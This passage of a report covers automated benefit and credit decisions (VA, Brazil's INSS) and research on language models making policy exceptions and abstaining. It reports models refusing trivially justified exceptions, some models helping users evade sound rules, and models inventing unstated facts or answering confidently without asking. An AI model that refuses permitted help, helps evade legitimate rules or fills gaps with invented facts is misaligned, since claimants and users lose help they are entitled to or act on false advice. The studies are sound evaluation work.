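The engineer also repaid a mortgage in India for twelve years without missing a payment. If the lender's formula counted those 144 months, her history would be 164 months long and her score would be 600 + 164 − 120 = 644. She would qualify comfortably without changing anything.

No counterfactual explanation can tell her this. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs to the system that would change its decision if they were different. The software tries different values for her months of American credit history and her card use because these are inputs. Her Indian mortgage is not an input. Her score is the same whether she repaid that mortgage perfectly or never had one, so the software cannot include it in an explanation.

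The refusal notice also leaves out her mortgage, because it can list only factors that the lender scored. Both documents would be accurate but would leave her believing that her card use and short history were the problem. Improving the search would not help. The lender would have to add foreign loans to its formula, or give her a way to send the Indian records to someone with the authority to consider them.

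Someone without a score has an even more basic problem, because she has no number to improve. The most useful advice the software could give her is to open an account and use it for six months, but she first needs a lender willing to accept her without a score.

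## Routine claims decided automatically: American veterans and Brazilian pensions

When credit-scoring software cannot score an applicant, most lenders refuse the loan. Benefit agencies also need a default for claims their software cannot settle. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software that approves some claims by itself and passes the rest to staff. The software at Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) can refuse claims as well as approve them.

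### Approve or hand over

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) makes monthly payments to the families of veterans who died from an illness or injury linked to their military service. It began phasing in automatic decisions on these claims in 2020. The VA's inspector general describes the process in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The software scans documents such as the application and the death certificate, extracts the data and checks them against fixed rules. If the claim meets every rule, the software approves it, arranges the payment and writes the letter. If the claim fails at any stage, staff take over, gather evidence and decide.

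Suppose a veteran had a heart condition that the VA had linked to his service, but his death certificate lists kidney failure as the cause of death. If no rule connects the two, the software cannot approve his widow's claim, but it does not refuse it either. A staff member can check his medical records to see whether the heart condition contributed to his death, though the widow waits longer for a decision.

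This default protects her because her claim fails one of the software's rules. But a claim that is unusual in a way no rule covers may pass every test, and the software will then approve it without anyone reviewing it.

### What the inspector general found

The software approved about 8,100 of these claims between September 2023 and August 2024. The inspector general's team examined 160 of them and found that the evidence supported most of the approvals, but nine had resulted in wrong payments. Causes of such errors included approving a claim based on a condition unrelated to military service, failing to check that the claimant was eligible, and setting the wrong start date.

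The review's main figure, that at least 2% of approvals led to wrong payments, is deliberately cautious. The best estimate was 418 cases, or about 5%, but it was based on only nine examples, so the plausible range was 124 to 713. Similarly, the review reported at least $2.7 million in wrong payments, while its best estimate was $6.7 million. Both amounts include underpayments.

Nearly all the approvals, at least 8,000, had a legal or procedural defect. Some defects hardly mattered to the families, such as an internal form that listed disabilities in the wrong order, but others could cause trouble later. At least 7,000 letters left out the "favorable findings", which are facts the VA has accepted in the claimant's favour, such as that the death was linked to military service. These findings normally bind whoever handles the claim in future, but a widow who hasn't been told about them may not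 know she can rely on them.

The decisions also usually listed the death certificate as the only evidence. An analyst had reported this in April 2020, but the department closed the report that month without fixing the problem. The department's quality checks were unlikely to catch it because the checklist for automated claims concentrated on whether the software had extracted the data properly and reached the right result, while the checklist for staff decisions also covered the evidence and the reasoning.

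The VA replied that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements" and that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. It agreed to improve the checklist for automated decisions but argued that this checklist should never be identical to the one for staff, which is designed to catch differences between people. But software can repeat one mistake in every case, and all 160 decisions in the sample broke the requirements on listing evidence.

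The department also questioned how the inspector general had concluded that claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error. The inspector general replied that the review had not concluded this. Early tests had suggested a higher risk, so the team sampled more of those claims and then weighted the results to represent all approvals.

The review covered only approvals, so it doesn't show how long other families waited for staff or how well staff handled their claims.

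### How Brazil's software refuses a claim

INSS pays retirement pensions, survivors' pensions, maternity pay and other benefits. In the first half of 2025 its software decided 543,419 claims for six kinds of benefit and refused 280,231 of them, or 52%, according to its internal audit *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026). The institute aimed to decide 55% of all completed benefit claims automatically by the end of 2025.

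A claimant fills in an online form and can attach documents. The software compares the answers with government records, chiefly a national register of people's jobs and contributions. It then matches the claim to a "scenario", a combination of answers, types of attachment and discrepancies in the records. Each scenario triggers a programmed action, such as requesting documents, sending the claim on for a decision or refusing it. Another tool uses machine learning to group similar claims and identify possible new scenarios. The auditors counted 536 active scenarios for these benefits, but INSS had no document describing them all.

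The software can refuse a claim because of one misunderstood question. One representative applied for a survivor's pension on behalf of an 11-year-old whose parent had died. After the form had recorded that the applicant was a representative, they answered "child over 21" to the question "What is your relationship to the deceased?" and "no" to a question about disability. The software refused the claim as if the claimant were a healthy adult, although the child's details were in the system. The auditors observed that such claims would be handled properly only if the representative gave untrue answers. The grandmother whose form offered only "parent" and "legal guardian" had the same problem.

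The software also accepted an answer that a one-year-old was legally emancipated, meaning free of parental authority. People claiming a pension for children disabled by the Zika virus had to answer the question "Optou pelo B60?" ("Did you opt for B60?"). B60 is the institute's code for that pension, but the form did not explain this. In 24 of the 36 refused claims that the auditors examined, the answer was no.

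Some people ticked a box saying they had no proof of their relationship with the deceased, but attached proof anyway. The software does not read attachments, so it refused their claims because of the ticked box. Some refusal letters nevertheless said that the documents did not prove the relationship. A widow who received one would reasonably think that somebody had read her papers and found them too weak, and might give up a good claim.

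### Rural workers with unconfirmed years

Small farmers and traditional fishers often have no payroll records. They can declare the years they worked, and the software checks them against other government databases. If it finds nothing to confirm or contradict a period, it marks the period as pending. The institute's rules then require staff to examine the claimant's documents or ask for more.

The auditors identified nine claims in which the required handover did not happen. One worker had declared rural work from January 2005 to June 2025. The software confirmed a little over 11 years of it and left the five years before that pending, recording that it could not confirm them. Together, the two periods came to more than 16 years, enough for a pension. The rules required a handover, but the software refused the claim.

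The nine examples show that a system can detect missing information and still give the claimant no chance to supply it, but they don't show how common the problem is.

### How often the refusals are wrong

The auditors studied 261 automatic refusals, not counting the Zika claims. In 110 of them, or 42%, the outcome depended on answers that conflicted with the claimant's documents or official records. With better information, these claims could have gone to staff, led to a request for documents or succeeded, though some would still have failed for another reason. By the time of the audit, 78 of the 261 people had applied again and 15 had won, all in decisions made by staff.

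Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public bodies, found faults in 10.94% of automatic refusals from early 2024 and in 13.20% of refusals that staff had made in 2023 (Correio da Manhã, 2025). By this measure, the software did slightly better than staff. If its rate stayed the same, about 31,000 of the 280,231 automatic refusals in the first half of 2025 were faulty.

According to Anota Manaus, a regional news site, the court also found that another 28.64% of the cases it examined had inconsistencies that could lead to a wrong refusal. Whether these count as errors depends on the standard. If someone misunderstands a question and the software refuses the claim because of the answer, the software has applied its rule correctly, but the person may still be entitled to the benefit.

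Approvals can be wrong too. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) summarises a later ruling by the same court. The software calculates a pension from the records it classes as valid and leaves out any with unresolved problems. The claimant may receive too little without learning that correcting the records could raise the pension. In June 2026 the court gave INSS 180 days to start telling people about such problems while paying them the undisputed amount.

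The institute officially maintains in its rules that the software applies the same criteria as staff and produces the same result. The rural claims contradict this, because staff would have had to consider the pending years. INSS created a pilot programme in March 2025 to check automatic decisions, but it had produced no results when the auditors finished their tests.

People whose claims INSS refuses can apply again, appeal to the social security appeals council or go to court. Winning an appeal doesn't necessarily bring prompt payment. Tomazelli (2026) reported in *Previdência quer concessão automática de benefício após recurso favorável do INSS* that the government wanted INSS to carry out the council's favourable rulings automatically to speed up the process.

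In September 2026, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice accepted automatic approvals but limited the back pay that people can win in court (Jornal de Brasília, *STJ limita atrasados do INSS na Justiça e libera concessão de benefício*, 2026). The court also requires INSS to let people add evidence before it refuses a claim that is fit for analysis (Azevedo, *STJ reforça regra para análise de benefícios pelo INSS*, 2026). This requirement also applies to automated decisions. If INSS follows the ruling, a rural worker with pending years should get a request for documents before any refusal.

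### Coverage and selective risk

An agency that lets its software abstain has to choose how many claims the software should decide. Two measures describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

coverage = (1/n) Σ gᵢ

selective risk = Σ gᵢeᵢ / Σ gᵢ

Here n is the number of claims, gᵢ is 1 if the system decides claim i and 0 if it hands the claim over, and eᵢ is 1 if the system's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

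In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 claims, 100 of them from people with unusual circumstances. If the software decided every claim, it would get 58 wrong. The agency instead sets the software to hand over any claim in which it has low confidence.

| | Decided by software | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 830 of 900 | 92% | 5 | 0.6% |
| Unusual claims | 50 of 100 | 50% | 15 | 30% |
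| **All claims** | **880 of 1,000** | **88%** | **20** | **2.3%** |

Abstaining has reduced the software's errors from 58 to 20. If staff get 10% of the other 120 claims wrong, that adds 12 errors, for a total of 32. But an agency that looked only at the bottom row would not know that the software was still wrong about nearly a third of the unusual people whose claims it decided.

INSS's only performance indicator for automation was the share of claims that the software decided. It did not distinguish approvals from refusals or measure whether the decisions were right. Automatically refusing a rural worker's claim would count towards the 55% target, while passing it to staff would not.

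### Why confidence can mislead

A learned system usually takes its confidence from the same formula as its decision. Suppose an agency trains one on old pension claims, mostly from city workers, and it estimates the chance that someone qualifies as

chance = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = (months of recorded contributions − 180) / 20.

A city worker with 170 recorded months has s = −0.5, which gives an estimated 38% chance of qualifying. That estimate is too uncertain for an automatic decision, so the software passes her claim to staff. A farmer with no recorded months has s = −9, which gives an estimated chance of about 0.01%. That is low enough for the software to refuse his claim automatically.

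An empty record nearly always meant that the city workers in the training data had not paid in, but the farmer's record is empty because his work never produced payroll records. The formula treats both cases the same way, and because zero is so far from the pass mark, it gives the decision on his claim a higher confidence score than almost any other. Raising the confidence needed for an automatic decision would send more city workers' claims to staff before it sent his.

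An agency could also have the software check whether it had seen enough similar people before. This would help with someone whose combination of facts was visibly rare, such as the young widower with two children whom Rotterdam's model might score. It would not help the farmer if the data contained only his months of contributions, because on that measure he looks like thousands of city workers. The system would need to record the kind of work he did and hand over claims like his regardless of its confidence. (A language model can also decline to answer, but its expressed confidence may be mistaken too.)

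### What a summary leaves out

VA employees decide veterans' own disability claims, but software prepares the evidence. A tool called Automated Decision Support searches a veteran's file and federal records and compiles a summary for the employee. In April 2026 Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, told Congress that the tool "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to GovExec's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing, but Dems worry*. Employees see screens that show which requirements the veteran has met.

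Faster decisions help people who are waiting for money. Devlin said the average claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025, although other changes contributed, including overtime and earlier hiring. But a tool can affect a decision even when an employee makes it. If the tool's summary leaves out the only doctor's letter linking a back injury to military service, the employee may refuse the claim in good faith.

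A 2023 inspector general's report found that the tool had missed relevant information and identified false evidence, leading to inaccurate decisions, according to The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military. The VA said it had since made several improvements, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025. Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, told the outlet that the tool was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed. In November 2026, employees were still reporting mistakes that could delay or deny benefits, according to *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026).

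The department's accuracy figures cannot settle how much the tool is to blame. In spring 2026 staff decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly, but only about 83% of whole claims were free of error. The two figures are compatible. If a typical claim contained three issues and errors were independent, the chance of getting all three right would be

0.94³ ≈ 0.83.

The 94% was the best result in two years but below the 97% of early 2022. In between, the VA hired about 10,000 new employees and began applying a complicated new law, so the tool is only one possible cause of the decline. To isolate the tool's effect, the VA could ask experienced staff to read a random sample of complete files without the summary, then compare their decisions with those of colleagues who had used it.

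Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a computer's output. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task and gave some participants a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid were more likely to miss events that it failed to point out. They also sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

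Results from a flight simulator may not hold in a claims office, and Anderson's account shows that some employees do look beyond the summary. But omissions are particularly hard to catch in claims work. An employee can check a false entry against its source document, but may have to read the whole file to find a letter the summary left out. At a minute a page, a 1,000-page file would take almost 17 hours, which is time the tool is meant to save. A legal right to human review may therefore achieve little if the reviewer reads only the summary.

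The VA had also planned a tool that would propose a disability rating for an employee to approve, but it told The War Horse it had paused the project indefinitely. It still expects generative AI to take on more of the process, including "preliminary adjudication", according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), a statement to Congress. Thomas, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, warned that the VA could find errors hard to detect because these systems are opaque. Employees reviewing such a claim would have to question the software's proposed conclusion as well as its choice of evidence.

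## Experiments in which language models could make an exception

Brazil's pension software refused an 11-year-old's claim because of wrong answers on a form, and it could not have done otherwise. A language model reading the same file might notice that the claimant was a child, but it might still follow the rule. Researchers have tested whether models do so by giving them a policy, the unusual facts of a case and the power to decide.

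### Flour at $10.01

For *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) wrote ten scenarios in which following a policy might be unreasonable. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has asked a shopper not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest bag costs more. Each scenario had six versions, which differed in how far an exception would depart from the policy. The price of the flour, for example, ranged from $10.01 to $25.

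In December 2024 the researchers gave the scenarios to 303 American adults recruited online. Each person answered all ten, at a randomly chosen level, and gave reasons. About 50 people judged each of the 60 combinations of scenario and level. The table shows how many made an exception in five of those combinations.

| Exception | People who made it |
|---|---|
| Buy the flour for $10.01 | 92.3% |
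| Run a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps at once to a family $1 over the monthly income limit | 79.1% |
| Take back a shirt that was torn when it arrived | 72.7% |
| Deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |

People were stricter about larger breaches. Only 40.4% refused the pizza order from just outside the area, but 90.6% refused one from 15 miles outside it.

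Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered the same questions and usually refused to make an exception, however small the breach. OpenAI's models were significantly stricter than people in all 60 combinations, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. OpenAI's o1 refused to take back the torn shirt because it was not in its original condition.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. The yes-or-no format may also have made them look more rigid than they would be in use, since a real shopper could phone the friend. The majority isn't necessarily right, either. A welfare officer may have no legal power to help the family that is $1 over the limit, whatever most people would prefer. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals might follow policy more closely than their participants did, and that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences.

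### Three attempts to make the models more flexible

To compare remedies, the researchers measured how far a model's refusals were from people's:

gap = (1/k) Σ |mⱼ − pⱼ|,

where mⱼ is the model's refusal rate in combination j, pⱼ is the human rate and k is the number of combinations. If a model always refuses the $10.01 flour, which 7.7% of people refused, the gap for that combination is 92.3 percentage points.

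The researchers first told the models to use an ethical framework, such as consequentialism, which judges an act by its results. This changed the models' stated reasons but seldom their decisions. When told to use consequentialism, GPT-4o still decided not to buy the flour, but the reason it gave was that spending the extra cent might upset the friend.

Step-by-step reasoning helped a little. When GPT-4o mini had to work through the policy and the exception before answering, its average gap fell from 45.3 points to 40.6. It differed significantly from people in 51 combinations instead of 60, but that drop may partly reflect the smaller sample of ten answers per combination instead of 1,000.

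Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, worked much better. The researchers trained some versions on people's yes-or-no answers alone and others on the answers with their explanations.

| Average gap from people, in points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
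| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 explanations per scenario than from 303 yes-or-no answers. An explanation shows what mattered to someone as well as whether they bought the flour. After training on the explanations, the model nearly always bought the $10.01 flour, giving reasons such as "It's only a penny more".

Gemini did slightly better with bare answers. DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a large number of answers can make up for missing explanations. But GPT-4o had as many bare answers per scenario and improved much less, so the two models, or the way each company trains them, may differ. The GPT-4o results also cover only four or five scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected the other training data.

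The last row matters most for unanticipated cases because it shows how the models handled scenarios they weren't trained on, such as pizza for a model trained on flour. The two rows above it cover questions the models were trained on. Both models were much closer to people on the unfamiliar scenarios than they had been without training, and Gemini, oddly, did better on these than on familiar ones. When the researchers shuffled the levels of severity, the models' refusals matched people's less well, so the models had learned to distinguish small breaches from large ones rather than just becoming more lenient.

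*From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes a reusable prompt as a remedy that needs no training. The prompt makes the model work out the user's goal, classify the rule and weigh the outcomes before it decides.

### Models as judges

Courts offer a harder test, because a judge who departs from the law out of sympathy may be doing justice or making a mistake. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A general had been convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

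The case had four versions. An earlier ruling supported upholding the conviction in two of them and overturning it in the other two. The general either regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the court. His later conduct had no bearing on the legal question.

The most revealing version combined a sympathetic general with a precedent against him. GPT-4o upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, and about 91% of law students did the same. Only about 40% of the judges upheld it, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from roughly eight judges.

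Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. They told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy, and it replied that the general's later good works did not reduce his guilt. They told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should consider the practical and moral effects of a ruling, and it upheld the conviction every time and gave realist reasons for doing so. GPT-4o had responded similarly to DiSorbo's ethical frameworks.

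Some newer models did respond to sympathy, though not always in the general's favour. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because they had to shorten some of the documents they gave it. This seems unlikely, since they report that those details were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

In a second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used an ordinary car accident. A court had assessed a badly injured passenger's pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law would limit this to $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow the full amount, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule requires the law of the place of the accident. In others it sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard favours the law of the state with the closest connection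 to the case.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Much of the judges' low score of 52% comes from South Dakota's standard. If each version of the case counts equally, the judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77% of the time and South Dakota's standard about 45%. The experiment treated the state where both people lived as the only correct answer under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt this, because the standard lets a court weigh several connections. The judges also applied the Kansas limit in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unfair to the passenger. GPT-5 applied it exactly when the law required.

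GPT-4.1 scored 50% for a different reason. It always chose the state where both people lived, which was always right under South Dakota's standard and always wrong under Wyoming's rule.

Whether GPT-5 is the better judge depends on what judges are for. Using it would protect people from a human judge's moods and prejudices. But a court that always followed precedent could never reverse its own rulings, as the Dutch Council of State did over childcare benefits.

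### Recognising a good reason and acting on it

Other recent experiments suggest that models are still strict but respond to circumstances. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. Nineteen usually kept the rule, and for most companies the newer models were stricter than the older ones.

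The researchers then changed the description by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victim's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a relative. Each change usually made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. A small survey of 132 people found shifts of similar size, but people responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to consequences. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors.

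A model can also recognise a good reason and still not act on it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 versions of models including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Invented users asked for help getting round a rule. In some cases the rule was fair and properly applied. In others it was unjust, came from someone with no authority, or was applied unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to break it.

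The models helped with 4.2% of requests to evade sound rules and with 22.7% of those where the user had a compelling reason. They helped with 24.6% of all requests that had a good case for breaking the rule. In more than half of all such requests, they discussed why the rule might not deserve to be followed, although human checkers thought the study's automated grader counted these discussions too generously.

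The users wanted help evading rules, not help asking an official to waive them, and some of that help could have been dangerous. But the models declined 59.6% of the well-founded requests that carried no such risk. A model advising the grandmother might similarly agree that the form makes no sense and then decline to help her get past it.

Deliberation doesn't always make a model more likely to protect someone a rule would harm. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) used scenarios in which following a rule would hurt someone. Deliberation made the open model OLMo-3 about 12 percentage points more likely to follow the rule. It also made Llama 3.1, which had strongly favoured protecting the person, about 7 points more likely to choose the neutral option of contacting whoever could approve an exception.

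Llama's decision to ask an approver may be better for a benefit agency, since the model may have no authority to make the exception itself. But asking works only if the approver replies in time, which the yes-or-no experiments could not test.

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) contains 1,200 workplace scenarios in which models and people could follow a company policy, depart from it or refer the case to a superior. In one, a distressed customer has accidentally broken a new product that the warranty doesn't cover. The scenarios added pressures such as an appeal to loyalty or an instruction from a senior colleague. Advanced models mostly followed the same patterns as people, except when breaking the policy would bring the employee a bonus or promotion. This tempted people, while the models tended to keep to the policy.

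### Exceptions for the wrong people

A model can also be too willing to make exceptions. In Pattison and colleagues' tests, Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests that had a good case, far above the average, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade sound rules. If an agency received 1,000 requests for an exception, of which 100 were justified, a model that granted them at these rates would approve 58 justified requests and about 300 unjustified ones.

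| | Justified exceptions granted, out of 100 | Unjustified exceptions granted, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 25 | 38 |
| Grok 4 | 58 | 302 |

Grok 4 would help more than twice as many deserving people, but it would also make about eight times as many unjustified exceptions. As with SAVE's citizenship flags, most of the errors come from the larger group. An agency that measured only how often its model made exceptions would miss these errors.

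Customer service gives the model more room for judgement, because company policies are often vague. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) built 40 return requests around ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy, such as what counts as "unused", and paired each request with ten simulated customers. Four models handled all 400 conversations. They could give a full or partial refund, a gift card or a replacement, refuse the request, or pass the case to a person.

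All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. Individual models were also inconsistent from run to run. When the researchers repeated some scenarios, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, with two runs matching 69.5% of the time. The least consistent was gpt-oss-120b, at 28.6%.

The 4.2% figure exaggerates the difference between models, because four answers are much less likely to match than two. If each model chose a refund or a refusal at random with equal probability, any two would agree half the time, but all four would agree only 12.5% of the time. Human annotators also disagreed about what the policy allowed, so there was no single right answer for the models to match. But even if both answers are defensible, a customer can fairly complain if her refund depends on which run of the software she gets.

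Anxious and outgoing customers did slightly better, and agreeable ones slightly worse. The strongest correlation between personality and outcome was 0.109, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in outcomes. The company's instructions had a clearer effect. Models told to be "very helpful" refused fewer requests than those told to be "direct".

These results offer only limited support for the fear that exceptions will go to whoever writes best. Vivid descriptions of suffering influenced the models in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, but sympathetic details had no measurable effect on GPT-5 in the car accident case, which had a definite legal answer. The risk is probably greatest where a policy leaves the most to judgement. An agency could test for it by having a skilled adviser and someone who struggles with forms each write up the same facts, then comparing the decisions.

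The wording of the policy can also change a model's decision. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which a DeepSeek model judged whether another AI system had broken a safety policy. The system had only found and paraphrased public health information. The model judged this safe under the original policy and a passive-voice version, but unsafe under another rewording meant to keep the same content. It had given the same answer in three runs under the original wording, so rerunning that version alone would not have revealed the problem.

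This one example doesn't show how often such reversals happen. Posner and Saran cite a study in which some older models answered the same legal question inconsistently in up to half of cases. But in the car accident test, GPT-5 still followed the law every time when Posner and Saran changed its instructions.

Earlier exceptions can also influence later ones. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested models small enough to run on a user's device. After a model correctly released one item, it became more likely to release a similar one that the policy did not allow, apparently because it copied its earlier decision without checking the new item's status. Stating that status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87% of the effect.

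An agency might want to give its model past decisions so that the model treats similar people alike. After approving a grandmother who was raising her grandson, the model might wrongly approve a grandfather whose grandson had already gone home to his mother. Clearly recording where each child lives would make that mistake less likely.

### Written exceptions or trained judgement

An agency that wants fewer unreasonable refusals can write more exceptions into its rules or train a model to judge when an exception is needed. Written exceptions are easier to check, but they can become hard for a language model to apply. For example, an allowance might stop when a child goes into hospital, with an exception for stays under 12 weeks that doesn't apply if the child has already had two such stays that year.

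*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested rules with this nested structure. The leading models answered all 43 simpler eligibility questions correctly, but in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 right in another part of the test. The paper proposes having a language model translate the rules into a formal language and a separate program apply them. That program gave the expected result in all 225 scenarios, which is less surprising given that the test also defined the right answers by formal rules. The program would keep refusing the grandmother until somebody wrote an exception for her.

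Trained judgement could help her even if nobody had foreseen her case, and DiSorbo and colleagues' results suggest that it can carry over to new situations. But it is harder to predict and audit. An auditor can read a list of written exceptions and see whether it includes grandparents. A fine-tuned model's exceptions are not written down, so the auditor has to try many cases and infer what the model will do. The training examples also reflect the views of the people who supplied them, in this case American online workers, who may not agree with the agency's staff or its claimants.

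The agency can leave less to the model's judgement where the agency knows what it wants. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave their models a definite rule for each ambiguity, the models' adherence to the policy improved by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Sauter and Schirmer made a model more or less sensitive to circumstances by directly adjusting its internal activity. They suggest that a legal system might need less of this sensitivity than a personal assistant.

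Posner and Saran propose that AI decide only low-stakes disputes that rules can settle mechanically, subject to review by human judges. A benefits agency could apply this by having software decide the ordinary claims while a model looked for people whom the rules seemed to treat unreasonably and sent their files to an official. The model's errors would waste staff time or leave the ordinary decision in place, but could not create an unjustified exception without an official's agreement. To test this arrangement, the agency would have to check a sample of the claims that the model had not sent on, since those would include anyone it had missed.

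## Whether a language model's mistakes can be seen

A model can send an unusual claim to an official only if it detects that the claim is unusual, and often the only sign is a fact that nobody has supplied. In May 2026 LITRG, a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, asked the government's new chatbot whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the answer began with a confident no. That is correct for someone with no other income. But repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner who also received £3,000 in rent might have to repay.

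A form could have asked for total income and blocked the pensioner from continuing until they entered it. The pensioner would then have known that something was missing. The chatbot instead answered as if the usual case applied. Further down, it suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold, but LITRG feared that people would stop reading after the first line.

### A missing fact and a silent policy

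Suppose a woman asks an agency's chatbot whether she can get help with food costs. She earns $1,700 a month and shares a flat with her brother, who earns $1,900. Under the agency's programme, which is invented for this example, people who buy and cook food together count as one household. The monthly income limit is $2,000 for one person and $2,700 for two.

| Do they buy and cook food together? | Income counted | Limit | Right answer |
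|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | $3,600 | $2,700 | She doesn't qualify |
| No | $1,700 | $2,000 | She qualifies |

She hasn't said whether they share meals because she doesn't know it matters, so the model should ask. If 95 in 100 siblings who share a flat also share meals, a model that always assumed they did would be wrong about the other five. Those five would get a clear, polite explanation of why they earn too much, and most would have no reason to doubt it.

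Suppose her permission to stay in the country has expired while she waits for a decision on its renewal, and the programme's guidance covers only people whose permission is current or has been refused. The gap is in the policy, so asking her more questions won't help. The model should tell her what the guidance does cover and refer her to someone with the authority to decide.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging models by whether they choose the right kind of response. If a missing fact would change the legal answer, the model should ask for it. If the available law doesn't support a conclusion, the model should withhold that conclusion but still help with the rest.

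Existing tests don't always reward a model for asking about missing information. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found two records in a test called ShARC in which the same would-be nursing student from Minnesota asks about a programme for Native Americans. The model is shown identical text in both. The expected response in one is to ask whether the student is Native American, but in the other it is "No", because of an answer the model never sees. A model that sensibly asked both times would get one of them wrong.

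### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models hold back from giving definitive answers. It contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the owner hasn't stated. A model passed if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what it could not answer.

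Larger models were hardly any better than smaller ones at declining to answer when they should. On one set of medical questions, models almost never declined. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which have extra training in working through a problem before answering, with the models they were built on. The extra training improved accuracy on answerable questions but reduced abstention by 24% on average. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct final answers during training teaches models to always give one. Instructions describing when not to answer helped but did not solve the problem.

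The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at where the failure happens. The models the researchers tested declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. The researchers then trained two open models on such questions and read their reasoning to see whether the models had noticed that information was missing.

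| After training | Noticed that information was missing | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 64.7% | 52.7% |

Assuming the models declined only when they had detected a gap in the question, each still answered about 18% of the questions it had identified as incomplete. Gu and colleagues then trained models to label a question as answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was unanswerable. After that, the models declined nearly every time they detected a gap. But this training cannot help with gaps that a model doesn't detect.

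People without a lawyer or adviser are especially exposed to a model's mistakes, because they often don't know which facts matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which models made up values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time without saying so. *DLawBench* (2026) describes a simulated legal consultation in which a client avoided saying whether an online post had disclosed a child's name or masked the child's face. The model filled such gaps with assumptions that favoured the client, and the result still read like competent legal writing. A benefit claimant who received similar advice might apply with false confidence, or accept money that the agency later demanded back.

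### Scores on questions about public services

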